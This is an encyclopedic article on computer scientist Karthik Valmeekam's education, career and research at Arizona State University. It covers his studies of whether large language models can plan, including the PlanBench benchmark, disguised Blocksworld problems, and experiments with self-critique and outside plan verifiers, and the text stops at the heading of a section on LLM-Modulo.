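# Karthik Valmeekam: education, career and research on planning with large language models

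## Education, doctoral research and present work

Karthik Valmeekam is a computer scientist who studies whether large language models (LLMs) can plan. LLMs, such as GPT-4, are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Valmeekam is the first author of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks for LLMs, and of several studies in which models from 2022 to 2024 mostly failed at such tasks. He did this work as a doctoral student in Subbarao Kambhampati's research group, Yochan, at Arizona State University. By mid-2026 he was an applied scientist at Amazon.

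"Planning" has a narrower meaning in this research than in everyday speech. Valmeekam's tests use problems where a program can check whether a plan works, and these problems come from a branch of AI much older than language models. By contrast, a reader can't tell from the text of a chatbot's travel itinerary alone whether the trains run and the museums open on the right days.

### Classical planning

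ASU News' *Nearly 50 years of AI at ASU* (2026) uses the Grand Canyon to introduce Kambhampati's work on planning. Most visitors survive the canyon because they study the trail maps, bring water and keep away from the edges. A machine needs similar foresight wherever it could make a mistake it can't recover from, such as driving a Mars rover into a ditch.

Classical planning is the simplest formal version of this problem. It assumes that the starting situation is completely known, that every action has a fixed, known effect, and that nothing changes unless the agent acts. A *state* is the set of facts true at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false).

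The usual teaching example is Blocksworld: a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard formal language for stating such problems, picking up a block from the table looks roughly like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
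               (not (clear ?b))
               (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (handempty))))
```

Here `?b` stands for any block, and "clear" means that nothing sits on top of it. The hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true. The domain's other three actions are putting a block down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it.

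In symbols, if $s$ is the current state, the agent can take action $a$ when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ holds the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ the facts that it makes true. A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and which ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

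Even three blocks can cause trouble. Suppose block C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One could move C out of the way and put A on B, which achieves half the goal at once, but then B is under A and the hand can't move it onto C without undoing that work. Starting with the other half is no better: putting B on C straight away buries A under both. The shortest plan takes six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. (Textbooks call this the Sussman anomaly.)

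A *planner* is a program that searches for such a sequence. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements and ten blocks in nearly 59 million, so planners estimate the distance to the goal to decide which possibilities to explore. A *plan verifier* applies the actions of a finished plan one by one and checks whether every precondition held and whether the goal was true at the end, which is much easier than finding a plan. Valmeekam's studies use a verifier called VAL. With a verifier, an experimenter can accept any plan that works, including one nobody had thought of, without a human judge.

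Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up solves any solvable Blocksworld problem, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Anyone who understands the rules can therefore solve these problems, so a model that fails on one may not have understood the rules.

### Early work on human-aware AI

Valmeekam earned a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering at Vellore Institute of Technology in India (2015 to 2019) and an M.S. at ASU (2019 to 2021), where he stayed for the Ph.D. Kambhampati advised him for both ASU degrees. According to his CV from early 2024, Valmeekam was a teaching assistant for Kambhampati's introductory AI course in 2021.

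Kambhampati had by then been at ASU for almost three decades. According to his CV, he received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1989, moved to ASU in 1991, and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2016 to 2018 (Kambhampati, 2024). His group worked on planning and on what he calls human-aware AI, which means systems that plan for people or alongside them, and whose behaviour those people need to understand.

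Valmeekam's master's work was part of that programme. Yochan already had a decision-support system called RADAR, for which Arizona State University lists grants from the US Office of Naval Research between 2014 and 2018. With RADAR, a person builds the plan and stays in charge, while an automated planner offers suggestions. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) lets the person challenge those suggestions. A user who dislikes one proposes an alternative, known in the field as a *foil*. The software then gives a *contrastive* explanation, which compares the two plans to show why it suggested its own.

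In a hypothetical case, the system suggests sending a fire engine from a distant station, and the fire chief asks why it didn't choose the nearest one. A contrastive answer might be that the nearest station's only ladder truck is under repair, so the chief's plan has an unmet precondition. The chief's alternative, called the foil, is also evidence of what the chief wants, perhaps speed or keeping the distant station in reserve, and the system uses this evidence to offer a revised plan. The system can give such an answer because the planner works from an explicit list of preconditions and effects, which lets a program look up exactly where a plan fails.

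The project appeared as a workshop paper in 2020, a demonstration at the AAAI conference in 2021, and a full paper in 2022 at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Valmeekam's M.S. thesis, *A Study of Explainable Decision Support for Longitudinal Sequential Decision Making*, dates from the same period.

His other early project, Relative Behavioral Attributes, was about how non-experts can tell an agent what they want when the agent learns its behaviour instead of planning from written rules. He wrote the paper with Lin Guan, a fellow doctoral student, and Kambhampati, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. It is hard to write a formal goal, such as an equation for "walk more softly". The main alternative is to show the person pairs of short clips, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers, but each answer carries little information,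 so the person has to give many.

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati proposed an intermediate method that learns named attributes, such as the softness or speed of a movement, from clips ranked by how strongly they show the attribute. The user then asks for more or less of an attribute. The attributes are "relative" because the user asks for a change from the current behaviour and doesn't have to specify an exact level.

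### The turn to language models

Neither of these projects used an LLM to make plans. Judging by Yochan Lab's publication list, the group's first step in that direction was a 2021 workshop paper by Alberto Olmo, Sarath Sreedharan and Kambhampati on extracting plans from text with GPT-3. In that task, the text already contains the plan, and the model only has to find it and restate it in a structured form.

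In their 2022 paper, Valmeekam, Olmo, Sreedharan and Kambhampati gave the model a much more demanding task. It had to produce a plan itself from the rules of a domain, a starting state and a goal. They stated the result in the paper's title, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The technology site The Next Web covered the work in July 2022, some months before its presentation at a NeurIPS workshop. The paper's benchmark grew into PlanBench.

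The new step was combining two areas the group already worked in, so this was less of a change of field than it may look. The group knew classical planning well and had the tools to generate problems and check answers. It had also been studying the weaknesses of large learned models for a while. Kambhampati describes Olmo's dissertation, finished in 2022, as an investigation of their failure modes.

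In his early-2024 CV, Valmeekam divides his research into two parts. One identifies the limits of LLMs in generating plans, particularly in classical planning. The other looks for constructive uses of LLMs alongside existing planners. People tend to overlook this second part when they quote the papers' titles. It includes a 2023 paper with Guan in which the LLM helps write the formal description of a domain and a conventional planner then does the planning. It also includes LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues presented in *Position* (2024). In this scheme, an LLM proposes plans and outside verifiers check them.

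### Collaborators

Sreedharan was a co-author in both periods, on RADAR-X and PlanBench. He finished his doctorate on explainable human-AI interaction under Kambhampati in 2022 and joined the faculty of Colorado State University. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 AAAI paper he wrote with Baier, Keane and colleagues, still lists that affiliation. In November 2024, Kambhampati listed Olmo, the other senior student on the first benchmark, as an engineer at the company Vianai, and Guan as a research scientist in Meta's generative AI group. Guan's 2024 dissertation was about getting reinforcement learning to work with less human feedback, the same problem that Relative Behavioral Attributes addressed.

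Matthew Marquez joined the benchmark work for the 2023 version of PlanBench. He also co-wrote that year's larger study of GPT models' planning abilities and a workshop paper on whether LLMs improve when they criticise their own plans.

Kaya Stechly joined the lab in August 2023 while starting a master's in linguistics at ASU, and began a Ph.D. in computer science at Yale in June 2025. In between, Stechly and Valmeekam were joint first authors of papers on chain of thought (the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer), on self-verification, and on OpenAI's o1, an early *reasoning model*, meaning an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought. Atharva Gundawar co-authored the fuller o1 study and led the work that applied LLM-Modulo to travel planning. He was also joint first author, with Valmeekam, Stechly and Vardhan Palod, of a May 2025 preprint about whether a model's intermediate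 steps have to make sense.

### Fellowships, doctorate and Amazon

Valmeekam presented a tutorial called *On the role of large language models in planning* with Kambhampati, Marquez and Guan at ICAPS in 2023, and co-presented it again at AAAI in 2024. Kambhampati gave a tutorial with the same title at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Kambhampati's tutorial slides follow the same division as Valmeekam's CV. One part covers tests of LLMs working on their own, and the next covers what Kambhampati calls "sane roles" for them, such as proposing candidate plans or helping to write domain models.

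ASU awarded Valmeekam doctoral fellowships in 2021 and 2024. He also received the 2024 IBM PhD Fellowship for his work on the reasoning and planning abilities of LLMs, and announced it on his home page on 1 January 2025. At least two earlier Yochan students, Tathagata Chakraborti and Sailik Sengupta, had held the same fellowship.

Before he graduated, Valmeekam was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Science in Palo Alto, where he worked on LLMs and planning from May to August 2024. In June 2025 he joined Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) team in Sunnyvale as an Applied Scientist II, where he works on improving Nova, the company's family of models. He lists this position in the June 2026 copy of his home page but does not say whether his job still involves planning.

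Valmeekam announced his doctorate on 19 November 2025, five months after the move and somewhat ahead of the spring 2026 date he had given in his earlier CV. He thanked his committee by their social-media handles. One is Kambhampati's, and the other four appear to belong to Huan Liu, Thomas Dietterich, Siddharth Srivastava and Sreedharan. Neither the announcement nor the rest of his home page gives the dissertation's title. His research with the Yochan group has continued to appear since then. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists the work on intermediate steps as a 2026 publication in the journal TMLR.

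Valmeekam also mentions the risks of AI once on his home page. He writes that while many people were caught up in the hype about LLMs' planning abilities, or "panicking about them taking over the world", he was busy helping his group "cut through the noise". This is an aside in a light-hearted introduction, made without argument, so it is little evidence of his views on AI risk beyond some impatience with the alarm. Kambhampati has spoken about the subject far more often (he called a 2016 panel presentation "Existential Threat, Moi?"), but his opinions do not show what his student thinks.

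## PlanBench and the tests of GPT models, 2022 to 2023

When Valmeekam and his co-authors began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022, other researchers were already reporting that LLMs could reason, based mostly on short puzzles. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) reviewed the usual puzzles: arithmetic word problems, yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, joining the last letters of a few words, and keeping track of a flipped coin. They thought these were too shallow to support such claims.

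Everyday planning is also a flawed test. If an LLM writes a plan for a wedding, readers can't tell from the text whether it worked the plan out or recalled one of the many wedding checklists on the web. Readers are forgiving, too. A list that runs from venue to invitations to cake sounds right, and since nobody follows it exactly, nobody discovers if one step needs something that an earlier step used up. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that people tend to give such plans the benefit of the doubt.

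Valmeekam and his colleagues divided planning into two tasks: knowing which actions exist and what each one does, and choosing and ordering actions so that they reach the goal without undoing each other. Web text helps models greatly with the first task, and a wedding plan, for example, hardly involves the second. They therefore put every action and its rules in the prompt, so that a model's score would depend mostly on the second task.

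In a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compares the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it, but now it mostly shows who has practised on lists of interview questions. An LLM has been trained on more of these lists than any candidate has studied.

### From generated problem to checked plan

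For each test, a program generates a random planning problem in PDDL. A translator then fills in English templates, one for each kind of fact and action, so a formal statement such as `(on red blue)` becomes "the red block is on top of the blue block". The prompt gives the rules of the domain in plain sentences, then usually one solved example, and ends with the new problem.

The model writes its plan with one action per line. The translator turns each line back into PDDL, for instance by taking the verb as the action and the nouns as the blocks. VAL then checks the translated plan. In the 2023 study, a plan that the translator couldn't parse counted as wrong.

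The standard Blocksworld set has 600 small problems, with three to five blocks each, and most can be solved in eight steps or fewer. In the first draft of the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward, a conventional planner, took about 0.15 seconds on average to find a shortest plan.

The 2022 paper had seven kinds of task. PlanBench, the 2023 version, added plan verification and has roughly 26,250 prompts. Its eight task types are:

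- Plan generation: find any plan that reaches the goal.
- Cost-optimal planning: find the cheapest plan, given a cost for each action.
- Plan verification: decide whether a given plan works.
- Reasoning about plan execution: work out what state a given sequence of actions leads to.
- Robustness to goal reformulation: solve the example problem again after the experimenters reorder its goal or state it more or less fully.
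- Plan reuse: solve a problem for which the opening steps of the example plan are enough.
- Replanning: find a new plan after something unexpected happens midway (in Blocksworld, the block in the hand turns up on top of another block).
- Plan generalization: spot the procedure behind the example plans and apply it to a new problem.

One four-block problem shows how the first two tasks differ. Red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 gave this plan:

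1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Unstack red from blue.
4. Put down red.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

Every step is legal and the last one achieves the goal, so VAL accepts the plan and GPT-4 passes plan generation. But steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. Nothing sits on red, so orange can go on top of red while red is still on blue. Without those two steps, the plan has four, which is the minimum because the hand has to lift yellow off orange, let go of it, lift orange and set it on red.

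For the cost-optimal version, the prompt adds that every action takes one minute and that the plan should take as little time as possible. GPT-4 gave the same six steps and correctly reported a total of six minutes, but its plan fails because the best plan takes four minutes.

GPT-3, though much weaker, found the four-step plan for this problem, probably because its prompt included a similar solved example. The example's plan was to unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange and stack orange on blue. GPT-3's answer was the same four lines with some of the colours changed. One correct plan is weak evidence that a model can plan, so the experimenters needed hundreds of problems.

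### The 2022 results

GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 plan-generation problems in the workshop paper. Instruct-GPT3, a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, solved 25 of 500, and the open model BLOOM solved 1 of 200.

The models did best when they could repeat the example. After the experimenters shuffled the goal facts, GPT-3 gave a correct plan for 387 of 500 problems. When the example stated only part of the goal and the new problem stated all of it, GPT-3 solved 110 of 500, although the example's plan still worked.

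GPT-3 scored zero on plan reuse. In one problem, the blue block was on the orange block, and the goal was for the hand to be holding the blue block. The correct plan was just the first line of the example plan. GPT-3 instead wrote a four-line plan that began by unstacking the blue block from the red block, even though the blue block was on the orange one.

The paper's title is more sweeping than its conclusion, where Valmeekam and colleagues say they do not claim that LLMs could never reason well about actions and change. They wanted a test that others could run on later models.

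### GPT-4 on its own

The 2023 study, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, extended the tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It added a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. A third, Mystery Blocksworld, is Blocksworld with its names replaced by misleading words or random strings. Later models do far better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that OpenAI's o1 (2024) solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems.

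The table gives plan-generation results for prompts in English. A dash means that the study reports no such test.

| Domain | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-3, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206/600 (34.3%) | 210/600 (35.0%) | 214/600 (35.7%) | 6/600 (1.0%) |
| Logistics | 28/200 (14.0%) | 15/200 (7.5%) | – | – |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 26/600 (4.3%) | 1/600 (0.2%) | 54/600 (9.0%) | 0/600 (0%) |
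| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 12/600 (2.0%) | 0/600 (0%) | – | 1/600 (0.2%) |

GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved only 37 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when given one example. The study's often-quoted average success rate for GPT-4, about 12%, combines domains where the model solved a third of the problems with domains where it solved almost none.

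For the chain-of-thought prompt, the experimenters annotated every action in the example with the state before it, the reason it was legal and the state after it, and GPT-4 had to do the same. In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 214 with this prompt and 206 without it, a difference well within chance. In the Mystery version, which uses misleading words, the score rose from 26 to 54. That was still very low, but the increase is more than chance easily explains, although Valmeekam and colleagues say it was not significant.

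They also checked whether VAL was too strict by scoring GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules. In the loosest version, a plan could use any action at any time, and no action made a fact false. A plan therefore passed if its steps, in any order, produced every missing part of the goal. About 39% of the plans still failed because they lacked a step that the goal required.

Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude from the lengths of the problems GPT-4 solved that what makes a problem hard for a planner doesn't make it hard for an LLM. The older models' results don't fit this conclusion well. In the study's first draft, neither GPT-3 nor Instruct-GPT3 solved any problems with five blocks.

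### Extra training and the human baseline

To test whether GPT-3 just needed to see more Blocksworld problems, the group fine-tuned it (trained it further) using a set of 1,000 problems with solutions, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, about 20%.

Valmeekam and colleagues call this a limited effect, though the new score is twenty times the original 6. The fine-tuning used a small dataset and OpenAI's default settings, so the result is weak evidence of how far fine-tuning could go. Kambhampati grants in his essay that more data and effort might raise the score, but says this would only turn planning into a kind of memory lookup. If so, a high score after fine-tuning wouldn't settle whether the model can plan, and researchers would have to test it on problems unlike those in its training.

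To test the claim that Blocksworld is easy, the group gave 50 people one problem each, recruiting and paying them through the online platform Prolific. The participants read the same rules that the models were given and worked through an example. They then wrote out a plan and translated it by picking actions from a list. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the group hadn't asked for the shortest plan. The other 11 plans each contained a step that the rules didn't allow.

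Because the sample was only fifty people, each given one problem, the true rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even the low end is far above GPT-4's 34%. A second group of 49 people, recruited for another part of the study, also worked without help and did about as well, producing 39 valid plans.

The participants and GPT-4 worked under somewhat different conditions. Participants could earn a bonus for a valid plan, and their instructions recommended pen and paper, while GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt had to write its plan straight away. The chain-of-thought prompt let GPT-4 write out intermediate steps, much as a person might on paper, but its Blocksworld score barely changed.

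### Renaming the blocks

The 34% score does not show whether GPT-4 worked out the correct plans from the rules in the prompt or relied on what it had read about blocks and stacking. Valmeekam and colleagues tried to find out by changing the names in the problems.

Drew McDermott had already used disguised domains in the 1998 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, to check that the planners worked in any domain. The original Mystery domain disguised a problem about vehicles carrying cargo with limited fuel. Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld instead, so that they could directly compare scores on the ordinary and disguised versions.

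In the version with misleading words, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and holding a block is "pain". One object "craves" another when it sits on top of it. The pick-up action then looks like this in PDDL:

```
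(:action attack
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (province ?b) (planet ?b) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?b)
               (not (province ?b))
               (not (planet ?b))
               (not (harmony))))
```

Only the names differ from the original. The four-step solution to the problem above, with letters for the colours, becomes: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a. A classical planner never uses the meaning of a name, so for its purposes this is the same problem. GPT-4, without an example, went from 210 correct plans to 1 with misleading words and none with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should survive a change of names. (Kambhampati joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, one could stop it by handing it a simple planning problem.)

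The collapse is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it wasn't reasoning at all. A model might reason a little about blocks and still fail when the same problem is worded in terms of cravings and provinces.

Renaming also makes the text harder to read. A sentence such as "object b craves object c, harmony, planet object a" is barely English, and the random strings are even harder to follow. People who can plan well might struggle with it too. The study's human participants saw only ordinary Blocksworld, so the results can't show how much renaming would affect people.

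Some of GPT-4's scores support this objection. On the problems renamed with misleading words, it produced 1 correct plan at first, 26 when the prompt included a solved example, and 54 with chain of thought. The same changes hardly mattered in ordinary Blocksworld, so part of the difficulty with the renamed problems may have been understanding the task. GPT-3.5 mostly replied that the renamed problems had no solution.

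Awkward sentences can't fully explain the lower scores, because GPT-4 also did worse on PDDL prompts, where renaming leaves the grammar unchanged. Its correct plans fell from 106 to 3 without an example, and from 75 to 17 with one. Misleading words might still have contributed to the drop.

In the 2023 study, the authors respond to the objection only by insisting that reasoning should be robust to new names. They come closer to an answer in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They reason that if a model can plan in ordinary Blocksworld and can translate between two vocabularies, the gap should shrink once the prompt supplies the translation. This makes the objection testable, because a short glossary makes the text much easier to decode without changing the planning problem.

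Other groups also found that wording affects the models' performance. Silver et al. (2022), in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, confirmed the poor Blocksworld results but had clear successes in a few of the 18 domains they tried. They attribute the models' performance partly to a commonsense understanding of the English terms in the PDDL. "Pattern matching" may be a less favorable name for much the same dependence on wording.

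Fine-tuning on planning problems didn't remove the difficulty with renamed problems either. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a fine-tuned model produced no valid plans for them. It tended to use the original Blocksworld actions instead of the new vocabulary.

Nor did progress on the ordinary problems carry over. By September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B had reached 62.6% on ordinary Blocksworld, the best score among the conventional LLMs that Valmeekam and his co-authors tested, and none of those models reached 5% on the version with new names. (GPT-4's earlier 9% came from the chain-of-thought prompt.)

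## Worked examples, self-checking and outside verifiers

When an LLM does badly on a planning test, a common response is to blame the prompt. By 2024 the usual suggestion was chain of thought: show the model worked examples with every intermediate step written out, and it will pick up the procedure. The chain-of-thought prompt in the 2023 study had barely changed GPT-4's Blocksworld score, but that was only one prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tried five, ranging from advice that fits any problem to advice for one very narrow class:

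- "Let's think step by step", added to the end of the prompt with no example.
- The 2023 study's chain-of-thought prompt, now called a "progression proof", which works for any PDDL domain.
- A universal Blocksworld algorithm: put every block on the table, then build the goal.
- A stacking procedure for problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.
- The same stacking procedure for towers whose blocks are always in alphabetical order.

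### Longer towers

The main comparison used 261 of the single-tower problems. These need almost no planning, since solving them only requires finding the bottom block and stacking the others on it in the order given in the goal. The table shows how many each model solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
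| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking procedure | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and her co-authors conclude that only the most specific prompt comes near the full improvement. Their numbers don't quite support this, because the universal algorithm, which applies to every Blocksworld problem, came within eight points of the stacking procedure for GPT-4 and clearly beat it for Claude 3 Opus. The table does show that advice about Blocksworld helped a lot, while advice general enough for all of PDDL was useless here.

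The better evidence against chain of thought is that accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, whichever prompt the model had. The examples showed towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. The procedure for twelve blocks is the same as for three, only longer, so a model that had learned it should have been more accurate on the taller towers.

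Models may fail on long answers simply because they have more chances to slip. A 20-block tower takes 38 actions, and a model that gets each action right 98% of the time would finish it less than half the time ($0.98^{38} \approx 0.46$). Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with long nested arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 one-step calculations can occur, and all five models they tried got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still collapsed on long expressions. Accumulated calculation errors are therefore an unlikely cause, but other slips are possible because the model must also find the right operation and copy the rest of the expression correctly.

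GPT-4-Turbo failed in a similar way when it had to join the last letters of a list of words. Chain-of-thought examples raised its score from 10% to about 51%, and examples with incorrect reasoning raised it almost as much, to 48%. On longer lists, its answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The model seems to have learned what an answer looks like more than how to produce one. Coin flipping was the exception, as accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached about 31 steps.

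Self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, didn't help either. The experimenters sampled five plans per problem, but for most problems all five plans were different, so none was the most common.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Another proposed remedy was to have the model check its own plans. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still check plans reasonably well. Kambhampati's group doubted this. They argued that if an LLM answers by something close to recall, the computational difficulty of a task need not have much to do with how well the model does it.

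In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested self-critique on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and they then gave it the rules and the plan in a separate prompt and asked whether the plan was valid. If it answered no, they added its criticism to the planning prompt and repeated the process for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 with itself as the checker, and 88 with VAL as the checker.

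Self-checking helped somewhat, although part of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. The problem was that GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid, or 84%.

That figure is easy to misread. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so most of the bad plans it correctly rejects never become final plans and drop out of the count. A follow-up, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gives a rate for individual plans: GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 18.6%. (It also rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. The paper puts overall accuracy at 71.8%, but these counts imply 82.4%.)

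An 18.6% error rate sounds tolerable until the loop repeats it. If GPT-4 kept writing invalid plans and each had an independent 18.6% chance of approval, the chance that it would approve one within 15 rounds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.186)^{15} \approx 0.95.$$

A checker that catches four bad plans out of five is therefore still a poor judge of when to stop.

The follow-up added Mystery Blocksworld and two other puzzles, again with 100 problems each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color. The last three columns use a *sound* outside checker, meaning one that never approves a wrong answer.

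| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Checker reports only "wrong" | Checker names first error | 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, then replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

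Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this on three of the four problems but not on Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. The earlier Blocksworld study found a smaller difference, 74% against 86%, with only 50 problems in each condition.

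Later work also weakens the general claim that LLMs can't check plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the model much stricter checking instructions than the 2023 prompt, which had left the form of the criticism open. The model had to go through the plan action by action, test each precondition and write down the resulting state. Without an outside verifier, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on Valmeekam's problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5%.

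The 2023 result therefore partly reflected the use of GPT-4 and a loose prompt. Self-checking still had limits in the newer study. On a harder Logistics set, Gemini improved only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld. A model's approval of its own plan also doesn't guarantee that the plan works, however often its checks are right.

### Repairing plans with LPG and VAL

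In their 2023 study of GPT models, Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried giving model-generated plans to LPG, a conventional planner. LPG starts from a draft, called a seed plan, and repairs its flaws one at a time until the plan is valid. The draft is normally empty. They compared starting LPG with an empty plan, GPT-4's plan, and a random plan of the same length as GPT-4's.

| Domain | Empty start | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
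|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 steps | 20.1 steps | 8.9 steps |
| Logistics | 77.5 steps | 144.4 steps | 51.3 steps |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 steps | 20.5 steps | 16.1 steps |

The numbers are average search steps. GPT-4's drafts, even the wrong ones, were often close enough to a solution to shorten LPG's search, except when the names were disguised. LPG's final plans were always valid, but they were longer when it started from GPT-4's draft, averaging 10.8 actions in Blocksworld against 8.5 from an empty start. Conventional planners solve problems of this size in a fraction of a second, so the experiment is more useful as a measure of the quality of GPT-4's guesses than as a practical way to save time.

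The other experiment left the repairs to GPT-4. When VAL rejects a plan, it can report the first invalid action and its unmet precondition. The experimenters turned this into English and sent it back to the model, for up to 15 rounds. Given 50 problems per domain that it had previously failed, GPT-4 now solved 41 in Blocksworld, 35 in Logistics and 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. The successful Blocksworld cases took fewer than four rounds of feedback on average.

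The 82% success rate in Blocksworld understates what the combination could do on a fresh set, because it covers only problems GPT-4 had already failed. GPT-4 had solved 34.3% of the problems unaided, so solving 82% of the rest would give a total of $0.343 + 0.657 \times 0.82 \approx 0.88$, which matches the 88 out of 100 in the self-checking study.

GPT-4's suggestions were less useful to people. In the same study, 48 participants saw a plan from GPT-4 before writing their own and 49 did not. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

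### Letting the model write the rules

All these experiments gave the model a finished description of the domain. In practice, specialists have to write that description, and the work is slow. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the description and a planner to search for plans. Valmeekam shared first authorship with Guan.

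GPT-4 received a short English description of each action and wrote its preconditions and effects in PDDL, one action at a time. It kept a list of the facts it had defined so that later actions could reuse them. After the last action it went through every action again, because a fact defined late might also apply to an earlier one. The test covered 41 actions: 22 for a one-armed household robot, 13 for changing a tyre and 6 for Logistics.

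Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's versions. Three were syntax errors, which a program can detect. The other 56 were mistakes about the world. For instance, GPT-4 had overlooked that the robot can't pick up an object while something else is stacked on it. The researchers explained these mistakes in ordinary English ("there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed"), and GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors in its versions. When asked to correct GPT-4's errors, it couldn't fix them all and sometimes added new ones.

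They then tried the corrected descriptions on 27 household and 21 Logistics tasks.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, VAL reports errors | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward plans, using GPT-4's corrected PDDL | 95% | 100% |

Fast Downward failed only because of mistakes in translating the user's goal into PDDL. GPT-4 often repeated the same plan even after receiving VAL's feedback on the plan's errors.

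However, the planner sometimes chose legal but odd actions, such as leaving a knife on a toaster. GPT-4 rarely chose such actions, and its plans also followed instructions about order, such as fetching a fork before a plate, that the PDDL could not express.

The method's main attraction is that correcting the rules once takes much less effort than correcting every plan. But experts found the errors in these rules. The study shows that GPT-4 can use a correction written in plain English, but not whether an ordinary user would notice a missing precondition. If nobody notices, the planner will produce a plan that follows the written rules but fails when carried out in a kitchen.

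### LLM-Modulo

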